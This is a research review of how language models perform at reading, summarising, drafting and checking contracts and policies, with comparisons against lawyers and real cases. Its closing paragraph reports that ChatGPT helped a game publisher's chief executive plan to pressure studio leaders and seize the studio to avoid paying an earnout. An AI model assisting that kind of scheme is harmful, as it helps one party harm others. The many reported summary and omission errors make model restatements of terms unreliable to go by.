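A third test removed the multiple-choice format. Three models read a description of a dispute over one of 145 newly filed agreements and said whether a given party should win. In a trial set of 60 agreements, they were right 76 per cent of the time from the description alone and 82 per cent when they also had the contract. Arbel and Hoffman defined the hard disputes for each model as those that the other two mostly got wrong without the contract. On these, the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which they take as a sign that the text matters. The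 gain is large, but 49 per cent is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. When the models had to write the missing clause, a grading model accepted 53 per cent of their attempts without the contract and 61 per cent with it.

### From a hidden term to a disputed one

The experiments show that current models are good at predicting what parties would normally write. Whether this makes them good at resolving disputes depends on why the contract lacks the term. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons: the parties may have disagreed and left the point open on purpose, they may have had a shared understanding that they thought not worth writing down, or they may never have considered the matter. Their test fits the second case best, since both sides accepted the hidden term. It also fits the third if the parties would readily have agreed had they thought of it. In the first case there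 is no agreed term to recover, and Arbel and Hoffman say that they can conclude little about it from their results.

An AI developer and a government agency might argue for weeks about facial recognition and then sign a contract that doesn't mention it. A model would still predict a term, probably the most common one in similar contracts, and might give it a high probability. The prediction would favor one side on a point it failed to win in negotiation. A reader couldn't tell from the contract alone that the parties had disagreed, because it would look the same if they had overlooked the issue.

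Arbel and Hoffman guess that most live disputes are the kinds their test fits, and say researchers could check this. Their own account of litigation gives some reason to doubt the guess, because parties tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so unusual and unforeseen disputes will make up a larger share of those that reach court. A hidden clause may also be easier to recover than one that never existed, because the drafters wrote the rest of the document with it in mind. The sentence about cancellations in the concert contract may be an example of this.

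The masking experiment is an even less direct test of how models interpret disputed wording. In the contractor's insurance dispute, the word "landscaping" was in the policy, and knowing what insurance policies usually say would not decide whether a trampoline falls under it. Arbel and Hoffman did not apply the masking method to disputed wording, but a researcher could do so by hiding a contract's definition of "identify" or "surveillance" and asking a model whether a borderline use falls under the word. The parties' definition would supply the answer. This would only test words that some parties had cared enough to define.

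So the article partly answers Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein. Some questions about what parties agreed do have a ground truth, and models do well on many of them. The objection still holds for a word whose scope the parties never settled. Arbel and Hoffman want a model's prediction to count as evidence, not to decide such cases. They want the model, version, prompt and settings disclosed so that the other side can run its own query, and they suggest that parties could name the model in the contract beforehand.

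Their case for this rests partly on the finding that different models tend to agree, but the models also agree on mistakes. On two of the five contracts that all six models missed, they chose the same wrong answer, and across the 119 contracts the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than a second independent opinion. Similarly, a majority vote of three models did not beat the best one on the life-insurance contracts.

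Models also agree less about what a party should do about a contract than about what the contract provides. In an experiment with 158,388 decisions, advice on breaching a contract varied widely by model. A company may understand a restriction and still ask whether breaking it and paying compensation would cost less than complying. The answer depends on how much weight the adviser gives to a promise, the other party's losses and the risk of a lawsuit. Two models could therefore read the ban on identifying people from images in the same way and still give the customer opposite recommendations.

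## Tests of models that summarise, restate or draft terms

When people ask a model about a contract, it usually restates the terms in its own words, which can be clearer than the contract's but state a different rule. The table below shows how small changes in wording can do this to the image clause. Two of its rows assume small additions to the contract: the word "intentionally", which OpenAI's contract wording uses for its surveillance ban, and an invented clause 12, which makes the exception available only to customers who have registered with the provider.

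| The contract | The restatement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer must not *intentionally* use the Service to identify people | You must not use the Service to identify people | A customer who only wanted to count visitors, but also received their names, is now in breach |
| The ban, with its exception for consenting users | You must not identify people from images | Adults who agreed to a face scan can no longer have one |
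| Customer *may* verify a user who has consented | Customer *shall* verify a user who has consented | A customer who lets consenting users log in with a password is now in breach |
| The exception, with the registration condition in clause 12 | You may verify adult users who have consented | A customer who never registered appears to have permission |

Losing "intentionally" or the whole exception makes the contract look stricter than it is, so a customer may give up a use it has paid for. Losing the registration condition or "unless that user is under 18" makes the contract look more permissive than it is, so the customer may break it while believing that it complies. The last restatement also accurately summarises the image clause itself, so comparing the two would not expose the error.

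The labelling guide in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of how models turn legal text into logic, states that a company that "may disclose" information is not necessarily required to do so. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which uses models to look for contradictions in privacy policies, lists as a limitation that a model may turn "we may share" into "we share", which could then seem to contradict another sentence in the policy. The paper does not count how often this happens.

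### Counting errors in summaries

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had current models summarise a set of contracts and then counted the exceptions, conditions and qualifiers they left out. The closest evidence is about privacy policies, which mostly describe what a company may do with data rather than what a customer may do with a product, and most of it covers models from GPT-4o's time.

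Older research often scored summaries by the words they share with a reference text. *Plain English Summarization of Contracts* (2019) pairs online terms with summaries written by people. One summary reduces a 78-word paragraph from the game Pokémon GO to 19 words. A common score, ROUGE-1, measures the word overlap between a model's summary and the human one. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024) reports ROUGE-1 scores of 0.34 to 0.43 for GPT-4o on ten user agreements. ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of whether a summary preserves legal effect. Replacing "must not" with "may" in the image clause leaves 23 of its 25 words unchanged and scores 0.94, although the new text permits what the clause forbids.

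More recent tests often have models label text instead of summarising it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, the best model's accuracy at identifying sentences about sharing data with third parties was higher than the rate at which human annotators agreed with one another. But "we may share" and "we share" both belong under that label, so a model can score well without distinguishing between them. Arbel's *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, an early test on consumer contracts, found that models made the text shorter and easier to read when simplifying it, but sometimes misread legal terms or left information out.

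*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* by Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) has the most useful count of errors. They built a browser extension that rates a website's privacy policy and answers questions about it. Twenty-two people asked it 368 questions, and the researchers checked every answer. Twelve answers left out relevant information, 12 repeated the policy's flattering language, eight were too generic, five contained invented facts, four misunderstood the question and two gave mixed signals. If no answer had more than one of these problems, 12 per cent of the answers were faulty.

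In the paper's example of an omission, the model said only that the policy explained the matter "under the relevant sections", which is unhelpful but not false, so the 12 omissions are not a count of lost qualifiers. The study also probably undercounts errors on questions the policy did not address. The model sometimes answered these from general knowledge without saying so, and the researchers accepted the answer if it was true and the policy did not contradict it. A true statement about which uses licences usually forbid could still mislead a reader who wants to know what a particular licence forbids.

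Freiberger and colleagues then changed the extension so that it searched the policy first, based its answer on the passages it found and labelled any general advice. They asked it 339 of the questions again. The invented facts and flattering language disappeared, and omissions fell from 12 to five. As a share of the answers given, however, omissions fell only from 3.3 to 2.6 per cent, because the new version declined to answer 143 questions. Declining was reasonable in 87 cases, because the policy was vague or did not cover the question. In 43 others, the search had missed the right passage or the question required reading the whole policy. The remaining omissions occurred because the search had returned only part of a list of user rights or third parties. It could miss an exception in a distant clause in the same way.

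*Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025) uses the term "overstatement" for summaries that turn "might" into "will" or leave out exceptions. To illustrate this and other errors, Dewri asked GPT-4o four questions about the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association. The model answered that users could opt out of data collection, although the policy only lets them edit their data and unsubscribe from messages. It also answered that IEEE would comply with a request to erase data under European law, without mentioning the law's exceptions. It listed the exceptions when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question.

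Another question asked GPT-4o for the purposes behind each of 18 types of data. For emergency contacts and location data, it gave plausible purposes that the policy does not state. When the question was changed to ask for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy, the model marked these items as having none. Four questions about one policy cannot show how common such errors are, and GPT-4o is now old. The results suggest that readers should ask separately for a clause's exceptions and for the points the text does not address.

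### What readers take away

Two studies tested whether people understand terms better with a model's help. Huang, August and Sundaram (2025) built TermSight, a reading tool that places summaries of at most 12 words beside the original text and colours them by which side each term favours. Twenty people, none of them legal professionals, read the terms of Reddit and of Poshmark, a shopping site, using TermSight for one and a plain reader for the other, with ten minutes for each set of 14 or 15 documents. They rated TermSight higher on all seven measures, including how well they thought they understood the terms. But they answered an average of 2.00 of six questions correctly with it and 2.15 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

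The questions required people to consult the original text, so the quiz could not show whether anyone had believed a wrong summary. The team checked 116 items behind the summaries and found five mislabelled for relevance or for which side they favoured. This check did not cover lost qualifiers. One of 113 example scenarios was plainly wrong. Under the terms, users do not gain ownership of content they download, but the scenario described a risk of losing ownership of content they upload.

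A twelve-word limit also leaves very little room for a nested exception. The summary "You can't identify people from photos unless they are consenting adult users" fits the limit and covers children correctly, but it omits that the image clause allows identification only to verify a user. Under this summary, a shop could also recognise consenting adults as they browse.

*Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* found that an assistant based on a language model clearly improved people's understanding of a privacy policy. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people either to read the policy or to use the assistant. On average, people with the assistant answered 2.6 of three questions correctly in 5.5 minutes, while those who read the policy answered 1.8 correctly in 15.8 minutes. The questions were about the types of data collected, data sharing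 and user rights, which are the main subjects a summary of a privacy policy covers. That probably explains much of the difference from TermSight, whose questions depended on details in a much larger set of documents.

The assistant's users also trusted the information more (4.5 out of 5 against 2.8), but the study did not measure whether that trust was justified. Six TermSight users compared the first summaries with the original, and one of them said the summaries were good enough to rely on for the rest of the session. This is reasonable if later clauses are no harder to summarise than the early ones. Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which would give readers a summary that omits "unless that user is under 18" and ask them whether the club may scan a fifteen-year-old.

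### Turning policy documents into rules

A restatement can also be written for software. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to turn policy documents into the machine-readable rules that a rule engine needs. Their sources include Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, parts of the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health privacy rule (HIPAA), and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

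The software first splits a document into paragraphs. Single sentences worked less well because they separated duties from the qualifiers around them. A filter then picks out passages that probably contain a duty or a ban. For each rule, a language model fills in a form recording whom it binds, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions and the requirement. A model checks the form for gaps and conflicts, and another step repairs them. The software can also use a logic solver to look for rules that contradict one another. Finally, it merges duplicates, marks the testable rules, and writes example prompts for some of them.

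This produced 385 distinct rules from the four documents. Processing them cost about 20 dollars, while an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule. Two people independently wrote rules for a sample of passages, a senior reviewer settled their differences, and the team compared the software's output with the result:

| Document | Passages found | F1 for finding passages | Similarity of the rules' fields (0 to 1) |
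|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 55% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 71% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 76% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 75% | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The F1 for the EU AI Act looks wrong, because software that finds 55 per cent of the passages cannot score above 0.71 even with no false alarms. The last column is a larger problem for Datla and colleagues, who conclude that their rules closely match the human ones. That is fair for locating rules but not for describing what they contain. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in wording, since a language model scored most fields by comparing their text. The human annotators also agreed less about a rule's hazard (a kappa of 0.64) than about whether a passage contained a rule (0.83).

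In a separate comparison, GPT-5 mini with the checking and repair steps reached an F1 of 0.98 for finding passages. The similarity between its rules and the human rules was 0.56 for requirements, 0.43 for conditions and 0.93 for exceptions. The score for exceptions is probably too high, because most rules have no exception and two empty fields presumably count as a match.

The paper's list of recurring failures gives a different impression of exceptions. It includes softened or dropped qualifiers, rules assigned to the wrong party when the relevant words are in another section, and errors with nested exceptions. The software can also confuse "may", "should" and "shall". This is serious for the NIST framework, because changing "should" to "shall" turns voluntary advice into a duty. Datla and colleagues do not say how often these failures occurred.

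The form may contribute to the trouble with nested exceptions. It stores exceptions as a list of phrases, and the image clause might produce two entries, "to verify a user who has consented" and "the user is under 18". In a list, these are two separate exceptions to the ban, so the customer may identify children whether or not they have consented. A single entry containing both phrases would preserve the meaning, but the form does not require one.

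*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a model turned a permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into an obligation to close it. This happened with an early prompt and did not recur with later ones, so better instructions can prevent at least some of these errors.

Datla and colleagues also tested whether their rules make an AI assistant safer. They used three HIPAA rules, including a ban on using genetic information for insurance underwriting, to check the assistant's answers to 60 prompts. Violations fell from 34 to 5 per cent overall, and from 58 to 8 per cent on the 20 prompts that disguised the request. But a language model judged each answer against the extracted rule rather than HIPAA, so the test would not have detected an exception dropped during extraction. The test also counted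 only violations, so an assistant that refused every request, including lawful ones, would have had a perfect score.

### Clauses written by small models

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four models draft clauses of 22 types, including restrictions on use. They combined each type with 34 kinds of legal failure that a draft might contain and three settings: contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments. This produced 8,869 scored clauses.

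Each clause received nine scores from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void, illegal or the cause of a lawsuit), for qualities such as legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and clarity. Its final level was the worst of the nine. An average would hide a fatal defect in an otherwise good clause, but using the worst score makes a poor rating more likely. If each score had an independent 10 per cent chance of being 3 or worse, 61 per cent of clauses would be rated 3 or worse.

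The actual figure was 59 per cent. Only 24 per cent of clauses reached level 1, and seven clauses in the whole study were at level 5.

| Model | Ready to use (level 1) | Seriously defective (levels 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Three language models acted as judges. Each scored the clause, then ranked the others' assessments with the names of the models that wrote them hidden, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models being tested. It came last, so any favouritism did not help it much. People reviewed about 10 per cent of the outputs, but Narayanan and Singh leave measuring agreement between raters to future work.

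Serious defects were most common in clauses on limits on liability, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), intellectual property, service outages, jurisdiction and privacy. Some drafts excluded all liability in all circumstances, which courts often refuse to enforce. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, capped a provider's liability at the fees paid, without the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Consumer contracts had the worst results, with 27 per cent of clauses at level 4, compared with 19 per cent for government contracts.

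When Narayanan and Singh grouped the results by the skill each prompt tested, the worst average was for applying legal standards (3.43), followed by handling nuance (3.35) and leaving out details such as notice periods and exceptions (3.33).

The paper describes the weaknesses of use restrictions but gives no separate score for them. Its example of a bad one is "Users shall not misuse the services", which has no list of prohibited uses and no way to enforce the ban. The problem is vagueness more than misreading, since a shop could not tell from this clause whether its camera may recognise returning visitors. When the models wrote bans on reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), they made them absolute and left out exceptions for lawful research and for making products work together.

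All four are small, cheap models, and stronger ones do better. Claude Opus 5.5 covered nearly all the expected points in the Japanese drafting test. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the best AI tool produced reliable drafts in 73.3 per cent of tasks. But companies that generate clauses in bulk have a reason to choose a cheap model.

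### Why drafts are hard to grade

A model asked to draft the image clause could give many right answers, whereas the question of whether the club may scan a fifteen-year-old under that clause has only one. The earlier redraft without nested exceptions, for example, shares few phrases with the original but has the same effect. A grader could turn a draft into a formula and compare its results with the intended ones for every combination of facts. But writing the formula requires interpreting the draft, and a model that misplaces "unless" when drafting may do so again when grading.

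Whether a clause is incomplete also depends on text outside it. Narayanan and Singh told the models to return only the clause. A confidentiality clause that does not mention what happens after termination is defective on its own, but many contracts deal with this in a separate section. The governing law also matters, because a limit on liability that binds a business in one country may be void against a consumer in another. Narayanan and Singh did not tie their scores to any one legal system, and they accept that lawyers could reasonably disagree about them.

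The right score can also depend on which side the grader represents. A provider that wants discretion may like a vague ban on "misuse", while its customer needs to know which uses are allowed. Graders also have to notice what is missing, but some automated graders are not asked to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for one grader of clinical notes, which told it not to flag omissions.

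Testing what a draft communicates could avoid several of these problems. The drafter would list situations and the intended result for each, and independent readers would then apply the clause to them. A clause that reads only "Users shall not misuse the services" would do badly, because the readers would have to guess how it applied to the shop camera. Narayanan and Singh scored the text of each clause and did not test how readers would apply it.

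## Comparisons with lawyers and records from practice

Lawyers leave out qualifiers too. In a test published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, lawyers had to say whether one party could terminate a contract for cause or breach. They correctly answered yes, but did not mention that in some circumstances the party at fault first gets time to fix the breach. All the AI tools in the test mentioned it.

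People deciding whether a model or a lawyer should read a contract therefore need to know the error rates of both. Few studies have given the same contract work to models and lawyers, and most of those used models that are now old.

### Questions from eight law firms

For the Vals AI report, eight law firms wrote questions based on their lawyers' work and supplied answers, broken down into points that a correct response must contain. Four companies entered their legal AI tools: Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), Harvey (Harvey Assistant), vLex (Vincent AI) and Vecflow (Oliver). An outsourcing firm hired independent lawyers to answer the same questions without AI. These lawyers had two weeks and thought the work came from an ordinary client. A language model checked each response against the law firms' points.

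Four of the seven tasks are similar to reading contracts. Redlining, the last task in the table, means proposing changes to a contract's wording or explaining changes the other side has made.

| Task | Points checked | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Harvey Assistant | Vincent AI | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages | 204 | 71.1% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| Answering questions about a document | 77 | 70.1% | 89.6% | 94.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
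| Summarising | 197 | 50.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 69 | 79.7% | did not enter | 65.0% or 59.4% | 53.6% | did not enter |

Harvey's redlining score is 65.0 per cent in the report's table and 59.4 per cent in its text. The lower figure is probably right, because 41 of the 69 points is 59.4 per cent and no whole number of points gives 65.0.

Vals AI prints a margin beside each score, such as 79.7 ± 4.8 for the lawyers' redlining. This matches one standard error, √(0.797 × 0.203 / 69) = 0.048, so a 95 per cent range would be about twice as wide. Even with the wider range, the lawyers' lead in redlining and the two best tools' lead in summarising are fairly solid. In extraction, none of the tools differs clearly from the lawyers. Vincent AI leads in answering questions by two points, 56 to 54.

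The scoring also favours long answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to include a required point. Vals AI found that longer responses tended to score higher on some tasks, and the lawyers wrote the shortest ones. A client could ask a lawyer follow-up questions about termination, but the test gave no credit for that. Scoring against a list of required points also does little to penalise an answer that includes them all but adds a permission the contract doesn't grant.

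For use restrictions, the tools' extraction mistakes matter more than their averages. When asked to extract any text related to disclaimers of warranties, every tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. A customer who asks for every limit on biometric data could likewise miss some, because a correct first result does not show that there are others.

In redlining, the tools did well when they received the old and new wording as plain text but struggled with a marked-up document. One licence agreement contained a single new clause, in which the licensor promised to cover certain claims against the customer. The lawyers found it easily, but Vincent AI could not tell the new text from the old, and Harvey listed the real change among several false ones. Some of these errors came from failing to read the file format, and Vals AI tested the vendors' general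 assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features. But the tools also had trouble when asked to amend one clause to meet several requirements at once. Most often they pasted in the standard text.

Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew its product from three of these four tasks after Vals AI had written the report, so the published scores probably overstate the market's performance a little. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

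The next edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025, covers legal research. Three legal tools and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about US law, and all four scored within four points of one another and above the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Because this edition has no contract tasks, the February report seems to be the latest independent comparison with lawyers on this range of document work. The tools in that report ran on models from 2024 or earlier.

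Models seem to compare better with lawyers in drafting than in redlining. LawNext reports that in the 2025 drafting study, the best tool produced reliable drafts in 73.3 per cent of tasks, the lawyers in 56.7 per cent and the best individual lawyer in 70 per cent. With 30 tasks, the best tool's lead over the best lawyer is probably a single draft, 22 against 21. Thirteen tools took part, and the highest of thirteen scores usually includes some luck.

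### Ten procurement contracts in 2024

The most often quoted comparison is an older one, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024). It used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, with the parties' names replaced. A group of senior lawyers checked each contract against a playbook, a list of standards that a client wants its contracts to meet, and said whether the contract met each standard and where in the text. Their majority view set the right answers. Junior lawyers, staff at outsourcing firms and six models then did the same review.

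| Reviewer | F1 for finding issues | F1 for locating them | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 32k | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2.1 | $0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.4 | $0.05 |

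The accuracy figures from Martin and colleagues indicate that the best model of the time roughly equalled junior lawyers on ten contracts, which is weaker than their conclusion that models are superior to lawyers for contract review. The cost saving of 99.97 per cent in the paper's abstract compares a junior lawyer with a model that costs two cents, and the models at that price were less accurate than the junior lawyers. The best GPT-4 version still saves 99.7 per cent, but neither figure includes a lawyer's time to check the output.

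The ground truth is less certain than it appears in the table. Senior lawyers agreed with one another less than any other group, with an alpha (a measure of consistency) of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for junior lawyers. If the experts differ that much, an F1 of 0.87 against their majority view may be close to the best anyone could score. The outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly, which is unusual for independent readers of real contracts and may mean they had a common procedure or compared notes.

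Martin and colleagues attribute many of the models' errors to misreading specific wording, whereas the senior lawyers paid closer attention to small differences in language. They also report that models often concluded there was no issue when there was one. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's recall of 0.91, unless the table counts "the contract meets the standard" as the positive answer. In that case, GPT-4's precision of 0.84 would mean that it was wrong about one in six times when it said a contract met the standard, and a client would care most about those errors.

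A later comparison, *Better Bill GPT* (2025), had models and lawyers check legal invoices against billing rules. The best model made the right approval decision 92 per cent of the time, while experienced lawyers did so at most 72 per cent of the time. The task involves applying rules, but billing rules are probably simpler than a clause with nested exceptions. Both papers come from Onit, a legal software company with a commercial interest in the results.

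### People working with a model

In most offices a person reads the contract with a model's help, so trials that randomly give some people the model and others none are closer to practice. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial of legal work, held in summer 2023. Sixty law students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without GPT-4, and graders did not know who had used it. On the contract, quality rose by 0.24 on a scale with a maximum of 4.0 and the time fell by 32.1 per cent, the largest gains of the four tasks. On the memo, quality fell by 0.07. Where GPT-4 improved quality, weaker students gained most, but the time saved was about the same for everyone.

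*AI-Powered Lawyering* repeated the design with 127 students, six tasks and two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither. One task was to draft a non-disclosure agreement (Law360, *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*). Graders marked accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and students did better with AI on four of the six tasks, according to Michigan Law (2025). These marks reward a well-organised agreement, but would reflect a missing exception only if the grader noticed it.

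The experiment closest to checking whether a set of conditions holds involved default judgments. A court can grant one against a defendant who never responds, but only if the file meets certain requirements. In a California debt case, for instance, the complaint must give the date of the last payment, sworn evidence must support that date, and the creditor must have filed within four years of it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to check seven such requirements, then had each review 12 real files. In half of the reviews, the student could see an AI assistant's recommendations.

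The assistant raised students' average accuracy across the requirements by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent, and reduced the time they took by 25.9 per cent. Students gained most on requirements that meant searching through many pages, such as the date of the last payment, where accuracy rose from 78 to 88 per cent. Students with the assistant also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not find these differences statistically reliable.

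The averages hide uneven results on the defective files, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch, though the numbers are small. Students working alone caught 11 of the 18 violations of the rule that a creditor must not ask the court for more than it asked for in the complaint, while students with the assistant caught 17. There was no such gain on the debtor's address, where students caught 12 of 19 violations with the assistant and 13 without it. Each group caught only three of the six files in which the creditor had failed to prove who owned the debt, a question that takes more reasoning than searching.

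The assistant first picks out quotations, and software confirms that each one occurs in the file. The model (GPT-4.1) then writes its recommendation from the confirmed quotations. This check stops the assistant from citing invented text, but it can't reveal a passage that the search missed. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

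Worledge and colleagues also summarise two trials by other researchers. In one, four intellectual-property lawyers used a specially trained model to check dataset licences. It is the only trial in the group that deals directly with licence terms. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the trial did not measure the change in accuracy. In the other, 206 law students read legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting, which keeps the original wording visible, including qualifiers such as "unless", cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

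The stage at which a person uses the model may also matter. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers in the 2023 trial, describes a further experiment. Law students who used AI early, to pull legal materials together, did better on later work even when they no longer had it. Using AI to revise a finished analysis was riskier.

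### Newer models and harder standards

More recent comparisons mostly test legal knowledge, which is different from working out what a particular contract says. At Stanford, sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Toohey (2026), *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that they also marked AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment did test the reading of particular contracts, and on its hidden clauses the models averaged 88 per cent and the lawyers 59.

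Models score much lower when they are judged on whole pieces of legal work. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for 28 models on a benchmark of professional legal tasks, each with a list of criteria. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6 per cent of the criteria, but it met every criterion on only 14.2 per cent of the tasks, and 13 models did not fully complete any task. The two figures are compatible, since a model that met each of 30 independent criteria with a probability of 0.936 would meet all of them about 14 per cent of the time (0.936³⁰ = 0.14).

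No lawyers took the test, and few would probably get full marks either, since the lawyers in the Vals AI report missed between a fifth and a half of the required points. Something like the stricter standard still applies to reading a use restriction, because one missed exception can make the whole answer wrong.

### A vendor tests its rivals

The largest recent comparison on contract review is *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), published by LegalOn, which sells contract review software. It covers 11 systems and 21 guidelines, such as a rule that a non-disclosure agreement must define the purpose of the disclosure. For each contract and guideline, a language model compared LegalOn's review with a rival's without being told which was which. It did this twice, with the order reversed, and LegalOn counted a win only if the same review won both times. LegalOn's product came first over 3,282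 comparisons, and its reviews beat those of the strongest rival, Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 times as often as they lost.

LegalOn sells the winning product, so the design deserves close scrutiny, and it has a serious flaw. LegalOn's software checked each guideline separately, with about 21 checks per contract, while the other models received the whole contract and all the guidelines in one prompt. LegalOn says that most in-house teams work this way, which may be true, but anyone can ask a general model 21 separate questions. LegalOn's product also runs on the same kind of foundation models as its rivals. The result is decent evidence that checking guidelines one at a time works better than checking them all at once, but weak evidence that customers need LegalOn's software to do so.

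The benchmark also measures preference instead of accuracy. A judge may prefer one of two correct reviews because it is better explained, and LegalOn does not report how often any system was wrong. The preference rates leave out ties, so a rate of 61 per cent could come from a small part of the comparisons. No lawyers reviewed the contracts as a baseline. Legal experts checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, but all the listed contributors work for LegalOn.

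If LegalOn spread the comparisons evenly, it was compared with each rival only about 15 times per guideline, so the results for individual guidelines are noisy. They are also not always consistent. On the purpose of a non-disclosure agreement, LegalOn reports that the judge preferred its reviews 2.4 times as often, but also that the judge preferred them in 74 per cent of comparisons, which would be a ratio of 2.8.

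One of LegalOn's examples reverses the guideline it discusses. The guideline requires a lease to let the tenant transfer the premises without the landlord's consent, but LegalOn warns that a careless review could leave the tenant with that right. The actual risk is that the tenant would need consent.

LegalOn's list of typical failures is more useful than its ranking. It describes models that confirm a right to review a manuscript without checking that the period is at least 30 days, treat a rule with two conditions as satisfied when the contract meets only one, and infer that a required statement is present from the agreement's general subject. LegalOn gives no counts, but these failures resemble the errors in the independent experiments on conditions and silence, and anyone testing a model on use restrictions could turn them into test cases.

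### When people acted on the answer

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's misreading of a policy is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow a claim after the journey. The chatbot had in effect removed a condition, though its message linked to the page that stated it.

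Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements and that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The tribunal member rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another. He found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

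The case is little evidence of how accurate language models are. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may have been an older system with scripted replies. The case is still relevant to liability, because the company that gave the customer the restatement paid for the missing condition.

In early 2025 a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote a program that used a language model to read the US Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts and mark the dispensable ones as "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and its output and reported in June 2025 that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued over a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

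The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model never saw the later clauses of long agreements. The engineer had also asked it to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, and a contract rarely contains the facts needed to answer that. A model that read contracts better would still have had both problems. ProPublica found at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had since cancelled, though it is unclear how much the marks influenced each cancellation. The department said its staff review such decisions, and the engineer agreed that the program had made mistakes and that nobody should act on its output without checking it.

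In the Krafton dispute, ChatGPT seems to have read the contract correctly. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and promised up to 250 million dollars more if the studio met revenue targets, an arrangement called an earnout. In 2025, when the payment looked likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying it. ChatGPT first replied that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. It then helped with a strategy for pressing the studio's leaders to renegotiate, or taking control of the studio if they refused. Krafton dismissed the leaders that summer.

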